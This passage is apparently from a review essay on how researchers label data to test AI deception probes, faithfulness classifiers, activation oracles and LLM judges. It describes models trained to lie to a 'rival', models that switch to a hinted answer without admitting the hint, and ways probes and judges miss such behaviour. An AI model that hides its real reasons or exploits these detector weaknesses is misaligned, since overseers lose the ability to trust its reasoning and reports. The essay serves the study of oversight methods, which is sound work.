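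Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so the test set can only include lies that some method can detect. Scores on it may therefore overstate how well detectors catch better-hidden lies. Still, the low scores are hard to explain by the labels alone, because two of the detectors also did poorly when the researchers gave an untrained model the same secret in its instructions.

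Agreement between labellers doesn't resolve the dispute either, because they can apply the same rules consistently even if the rules are wrong. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge detailed rules for separating deception from honest mistakes and from openly harmful answers. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 of 0.916. But the rules count lies told on instruction as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such cases involve any intent to deceive.

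Experts sometimes disagree even when they use the same categories. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled 600 scenarios for deception. Their agreement was almost perfect in most subject areas, but in education kappa was only 0.554 for the models' replies. There, they had difficulty telling evasive wording from the simplifications that teachers normally make. More evidence about the text might not have helped, since they had to decide when a simplification becomes misleading.

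### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) quantifies how much a definition can matter. To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers often add a hint at a wrong answer to a question. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young collected 10,276 such switches from 12 models and had three classifiers label all of them.

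One classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and labeled 74.4% of the cases faithful. A pipeline that also sends cases without a match to a panel of three language models labeled 82.6% faithful. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning treats the hint as a reason for the answer, labeled 69.7% faithful.

Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. The pipeline labels this reasoning faithful because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet labels it unfaithful because it doesn't give the hint as a reason for the answer. Sonnet's definition seems closer to what most people want from a faithful explanation, because the model changed its answer after seeing the hint and then presented the new answer as its own work.

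The following counts show where the pipeline and Sonnet disagree.

| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful only for the pipeline | Faithful only for Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 883 | 2 | +881 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 267 | 52 | +215 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 151 | 297 | −146 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 313 | 230 | +83 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 432 | 141 | +291 |
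| All | 10,276 | 2,046 | 722 | +1,324 |

The 1,324 cases in the last row make up the gap of 12.9 percentage points. Young attributes this gap to the two definitions rather than to measurement error. The counts only partly support this, because the definitions can't explain the 722 cases that only Sonnet found faithful. Reasoning that gives a hint as the reason for its answer must also mention the hint, at least indirectly, so at least one classifier must have made a mistake in each of these cases. In one example, Sonnet took the phrase "expected format" as a reference to a metadata hint, which seems too generous.

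The definitions could explain up to 2,046 of the 2,768 disagreements. This explanation is most plausible for hints that state someone's opinion, where the disagreements run almost entirely in one direction, and these account for two-thirds of the gap. But a systematic error would produce the same pattern, for example if Sonnet tended to miss an acknowledged hint when a long calculation followed it. Young has no human labels that could rule this out. A latent class model couldn't distinguish the two explanations either, because its hidden class could represent mention, reliance or a mixture of the two.

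People could separate the two explanations by reading a few hundred of the disputed cases and judging whether the reasoning in each mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason. These judgments would give each classifier an error rate under its own definition, and any disagreement not explained by those errors would be due to the definitions.

The 8.2-point gap between the text patterns and the pipeline looks more like error. The pipeline keeps every match and adds cases, so either the patterns missed real mentions or the panel counted mentions that weren't there. Young's pattern-matching rates for each hint type average about 82%, which conflicts with the overall rate of 74.4%, so it is unclear which hints account for the gap.

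Changing the definition can also reorder the models, even if each definition is applied correctly. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. A model that often mentions hints without admitting their influence does well under one definition and badly under the other.

### Labels that coincide in training

Even when all the labels are correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned from them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either one, and checking the labels would not show which.

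In a conversation with a rival, the true bit and the called-for answer are opposites, so a probe's AUCs for the two must add up to one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, until it gave rivals the wrong answer every time. On these conversations, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the called-for answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals reached 1.000 for the truth, so the 0.006 alone does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

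The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it, which would be little evidence of what the model believes. Probes trained on allies also don't always follow the answer that was called for. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, these probes still predicted the truth with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97.

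Testing on more conversations with allies doesn't reveal the problem. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals, their AUCs for predicting the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

Many deception probes could have a similar weakness. If a model always obeys an instruction to lie and never lies without one, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" mark the same examples throughout the training data. The labels differ when a model ignores the instruction or lies without one, and deception detectors are meant to catch the second case. Finding out which label a probe follows requires test conversations of both kinds.

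### Expert explanations as the reference

Using published expert findings instead of the judge's labels doesn't guarantee that the meaning of the reference labels is settled. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments on parts of a language model and describes what each part does. They compared its descriptions with those from six earlier analyses by human researchers, and used GPT-5 to decide which expert description each one matched.

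Some of the mismatches came from the experts' labels. Earlier researchers had described one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, as a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this mixed behaviour accurately would lose points, even if GPT-5 matched every description correctly.

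The experts may still be right despite the 42%, because they had studied the head on one narrow task and it may behave differently on other text. It is also unclear from the name how often a head must attend to the previous token to qualify. The description could be accurate for the task but misleading as a general account, and a score based on matching it can't show whether this is so.

Another weakness of published references is that models may have read them. Claude Opus 4.1, which powers the agent, could list the components of one of the six published analyses from memory, and GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling it. An agent can therefore score well by repeating what the experts wrote, including their mistakes. Memory doesn't fully explain this agent's score, because its accuracy fell sharply once the researchers replaced more than about 70% of its experimental results with noise.

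### Defining the condition before scoring the test

The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests recommends that, before reporting any score, a company state precisely what condition its test detects and how people with the condition differ from people without it. The condition can be any identifiable state, not just a disease, including one that should prompt treatment. A practical category such as "high-stakes conversation" would therefore also qualify if someone defined it clearly.

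The company should then say what it compared the test with. If it used a reference standard, meaning the best available method for establishing the condition, it can report sensitivity and specificity. If not, it should do the same calculations but call the results positive and negative percent agreement. It should also describe the comparison method and publish the full two-by-two table with confidence intervals. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone, because that figure doesn't show the direction of the disagreements.

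The FDA's 2003 draft guidance reserved "sensitivity" for comparisons with a "perfect standard", one with a negligible risk of error. The final guidance, which is not binding, also allows the term for comparisons with the best available method, as decided by doctors, laboratories and regulators. A figure that the FDA would call sensitivity can therefore still be biased by errors in the reference.

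Under this rule, most probe papers would have to reword their results. A person who also consulted the archives could check whether a surveyor existed more reliably than Claude with a search engine. The table rewords three results to follow the rule.

| Study | Usual wording | Wording under the FDA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | The probe catches 65% of hallucinated entities and wrongly flags 10% of the others | 65% positive and 90% negative agreement with Claude Sonnet 4, which searched the web and marked entities as unsupported or unverifiable |
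| McKenzie and colleagues | The probe catches 43% of high-stakes conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others | 43% positive and 99% negative agreement with GPT-4o, on conversations that GPT-4o rated as clear cases |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is 94.8% faithful | The pipeline found a mention of the hint in 94.8% of the cases where DeepSeek-R1 switched to the hinted answer |

An AUC would need similar wording, such as "AUC against Claude's labels". The rule doesn't change any numbers, so it does nothing about shared errors, but it does make it harder to mistakenly compare scores that measure different things. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints 39% of the time. Young's figure is 94.8%, but the two studies used different prompts and different classifiers, so their results don't necessarily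 contradict each other.

Researchers who want to report sensitivity could construct a reference standard, which the FDA allows if experts fix the criteria independently of the new test's results. This seems feasible for invented entities, because the criteria could list which archives and catalogues a reviewer must search before calling a name invented. Researchers still disagree about whether roleplay and instructed lies count as deception. A paper on a deception probe could treat those cases like unclear test results and report the probe's agreement with the labels twice, once counting them as deception and once not.

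## Tests whose answers are planted or measured

A reviewer can look up the county surveyor in an archive, but no archive records why a language model gave an answer or what information it withheld. To get reference labels for these questions, researchers can either train a fact or habit into a model, so that they know the answer before the test starts, or run an experiment on the model and use the outcome as the label.

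### Secret words

One kind of planted answer is a secret word, such as "moon". Karvonen and colleagues had their activation oracle (a reader that answers questions) recover the word from a model trained never to write it. A program can grade the reply by comparing it with the right word, so the test needs no judge. The word also isn't in the prompt, so an oracle can't succeed by reconstructing the text. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

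They also observed that oracles often answer even when they have little to go on. With known answers, researchers can test whether an oracle's confidence means anything. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, did this for four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per oracle. Their calibration error sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and computes

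ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Zero is perfect. The AUC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Each cell gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Answers correct | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
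| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probability of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number an oracle writes is useless, since one oracle wrote "100" on practically every sample and was right 22% of the time. Agreement among sampled answers works much better. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used it to filter the answers of an oracle that was right on 46.6% of samples. Of the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but these covered just 19.4% of the samples, so the filter discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers.

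The last row of the table shows that a score can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, even when the label is certain. One oracle's accuracy on the same activations rose from 22% to 59% when it had to choose among the 20 words. Most of its free-text errors were generic words like "secret" or "password" that displaced the right answer. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidate words and can't choose the best layer by checking accuracy on the task itself, as Torrielli and colleagues did. For one model, accuracy was 6% when the activations were read halfway through the network and 41% when they were read three-quarters of the way through.

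### The same habit, trained in seven ways

A secret word is also an unusual thing for a model to have, and training a model intensively on one narrow habit may leave traces that are easier to read than anything it learns in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

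The researchers trained models to have each quirk in seven ways. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that mention the quirk indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. Each of these three methods had one version that used only quirk data and one that added an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, the researchers mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real habit might arise. They adjusted the training so that the different models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

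To measure how often that was, they used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. They first tested it on responses whose correct labels they knew, and its accuracy at spotting a quirk was 99.2% for the cake facts, 98.9% for the submarines and 88.6% for the Italian food. To grade the interpretability methods, they used a separate step in which one language model guessed the quirk from an activation oracle's descriptions and a judge decided whether the guess was right. They don't give an overall accuracy for this judge, but they estimated its false alarms by having it look for one quirk in models trained on another, and it wrongly accepted at most 6.4% of guesses.

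The training method made a large difference to how often the guesses were right. They were right 41% of the time across all the directly trained models, 11% for models with the quirk worked into normal training, and 16% for "student" models trained to imitate the quirky ones. Another interpretability method translates activations into the words they are closest to. It put 69% of the probability on submarine-related words in one model and 3% in another, although the two models mentioned submarines at similar rates (75% and 81% of military prompts).

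The judge's false alarms can't explain gaps this large, and retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little. But adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in only two of eight comparisons. It made the quirk easier to find in two and made no real difference in the other four. A method's score on one planted quirk therefore depends heavily on how the quirk was planted. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many different ways.

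The models have only about a billion parameters, and the quirks are much simpler than deception. The matching also assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on every version of a quirk. If it misses more of the Italian-food responses from one version, that version's quirk is actually stronger than the others'. Still, models trained with the most realistic method were usually among the hardest to interpret, which suggests tests on conventionally planted quirks are too easy.

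### Measuring the answer by editing the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, studies odd behaviour that a model already has instead of planting it. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for such behaviour and finds out by experiment what changes it.

The pipeline starts with prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are. If something odd happens in at least 30% of them, Claude writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on. An agent built on the same model then runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and compares the rates. A judge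 then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 remain.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it treated "max" as the largest possible result. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, and with "upper" and "lower" it appeared in about 57%. Removing the rest of the script made no difference, which rules out the surrounding code as the cause.

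Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured rates, and only the rates serve as labels. Karvonen and colleagues think that many of the explanations, even convincing ones, are partly wrong or leave out an important cause. The rates don't depend on whether the agent understood the behaviour. A weaker agent would find less interesting edits, but their effects would be just as real.

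The labels apply to claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The researchers drop claims that fall in between, so fewer labels are wrong due to chance. If a behaviour occurs half of the time and an edit has no effect, two samples of 30 will differ by 50 points or more about 1 time in 7,000. With samples of 10, this happens about 1 time in 25. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline with samples of 10, so some of its large effects could be due to chance.

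CHIVE still relies on a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for every response, and the researchers report no human check of its answers. But the judge's task is easier here, because it only has to recognise a specific behaviour in a text. Its errors also partly cancel in the comparison. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after the edit, the measured change is the true change times the judge's Youden index J, as with the difference between two methods' approval rates. With a J of 0.8, a true change of 60 points would appear as 48, and the claim would drop out of the test set rather than get a wrong label. Apart from chance, a true change of 30 points or more could appear as 15 or less only if J were 0.5 or lower.

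The errors don't cancel if the edit affects the judge. The fixed question for randomNum asks whether the response treats the "max" parameter as the upper limit. After the renaming there is no "max", so an overly literal judge might answer "no" even if Gemma made the same mistake with "a". That is unlikely here, because the judge still found the error in over half of the responses with "upper" and "lower", but other edits may have no such check.

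### Whether the tools helped

Karvonen and colleagues used these labels to test three interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B with three predictors.

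| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Neither more queries nor an overnight search for better prompts helped Claude. The researchers had used language models to filter out claims with vague causes, which could have changed the result in the same way as testing only on clear cases. But the tools did no better on the full set of 4,433 claims.

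The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions changed them on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". This lowered the predictor's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. The descriptions normally mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

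This also helps explain why the same tools do well on planted quirks. A secret word stands out because it is in the activations but nowhere in the text, so looking for concepts that don't belong is a good strategy. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has access to.

Defenders of these tools say their main use is to suggest explanations that researchers can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, the first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the descriptions may have contained hints. Still, this comparison is reasonable to ask for, and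 most of the case studies that Anthropic publishes with its models don't include it.

Measured labels have a drawback too. CHIVE can cover only behaviours whose cause can be isolated by editing the prompt, and nobody needs an interpretability tool for those because they can run the edit. In a post on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the company uses the tools for harder questions, such as whether a model knew that it was concealing something. A tool could detect such a state well but be no help in predicting the effect of an edit. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence until the tools do better on cases researchers can check.

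Planted and measured tests both get reliable labels by using unusual cases. The planted quirks are probably too easy to find, and CHIVE's behaviours, mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, are simpler than those auditors worry about.

### Descriptions that still need a judge

Many activation readers produce open-ended descriptions, and planted words or measured rates can't be used to check everything in them. Someone still has to decide whether each statement is specific enough to be wrong and whether it is made up.

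Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a benchmark of eleven tasks for activation oracles. Some tasks have exact answers, such as a secret word or a number in a hidden sum. Others use a language model to judge whether a description is vague or contains invented details. Vagueness and invention need to be tested together, because an oracle can avoid inventing anything by saying nothing specific. When the researchers changed the training data to make the oracle more specific, its measured hallucinations increased at first. They attribute this to the oracle making more claims that could be wrong.

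They warn that judges are noisy on open-ended answers and that several of their scores depend on the wording of the prompt. They also tried to train an oracle on a judge's ratings but struggled to get the judge to distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria. They recommend that people read a sample of the outputs from every new oracle. Karvonen and colleagues had similar trouble using a judge to grade written explanations in the CHIVE study. The explanations often came close to the right cause without naming it, and longer ones could score well by including more guesses.

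In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge break the descriptions from natural language autoencoders into separate claims. The judge compared each claim with the text that had produced the activation, and had to quote the passage that supported or contradicted it. In four models released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a language model that saw only the description picked the real continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

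A description can be useful even when it is false. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three different names, all wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was about somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues' judge checks claims against the text, but an activation may contain information that the text does not. The 76% to 93% is therefore not an error rate for what the descriptions reveal about the model, and Lek and colleagues don't present it as one. In the secret-word task, an oracle that correctly names "moon" makes a claim the text doesn't support, so this judge would count the right answer as a confabulation. Running the judge on that task would show how often this happens. The text does, however, show whether the singer's name is correct.

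Lek and colleagues also found that confabulation grew during training, as the descriptions got better at helping a second network rebuild the activation. A different training objective lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with their own standard versions. The same judge scored both versions, so a constant bias would affect this difference less than it affects the figures of 76% to 93%. They acknowledge that they rely on automated judgments throughout.

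### Calibrating a judge with planted items

When researchers must use a judge, they can count its misses and false alarms on planted items, as Obeso and colleagues did with factual errors and Szablewski and colleagues did with quirks. These counts give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers can use in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on natural text as on the text used to calibrate it. In the quirk results, the same judge was wrong on 0.8% of responses for the false facts about cake and on 11.4% for the preference for Italian food, where it had to decide whether a response showed a real preference or only mentioned a dish. Calibrating the judge on the false facts would therefore have greatly understated its error rate on the preference. Judging properties like deception or vagueness is probably more like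 judging the preference than judging the false facts.

Ordinary responses can provide a partial check. The judge flagged 3.0% of an untrained model's answers to food questions, so its false-alarm rate on those answers is at most 3.0%. Its kappa implies that about half of the calibration responses had the quirk. If its false-alarm rate on the calibration responses was also at most 3.0%, it must have missed between 20% and 23% of the responses with the quirk, because it was wrong on 11.4% overall. If that rate was higher, the calibration rates don't carry over to ordinary answers.

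A mismatch between planted and natural items biases the corrected estimate, just as error rates borrowed from another model do, and the bias matters most for rare behaviours. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on planted items might keep that sensitivity on natural text but wrongly flag 15% of the responses that lack the property. If 5% of natural responses have the property, correcting with the error rates from the planted items gives an estimate of 16%, about three times the true rate.

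Planted errors are also likely to understate how often a judge and a probe miss the same errors. A model that inserts a wrong date into a text usually has to represent that date as wrong. The errors most likely to get past both the judge and the probe come from falsehoods that the models all represent as true. Few planted errors will be of this kind, so the measured overlap in misses could be close to zero even if it is large on natural text.

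CHIVE's measured labels can be used to calibrate a judge on natural behaviour instead. Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims about causes from the transcript alone, and checking its answers against the experiments gave a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 74%, for a Youden index of 0.47. These rates come from claims with fairly concrete causes. The judge would probably do somewhat worse on vaguer ones, since its AUC was lower on the unfiltered set. A claim that no edit can test, such as that a model privately suspected it was being evaluated, has no measured label, so the judge's error rate on such claims remains unknown.
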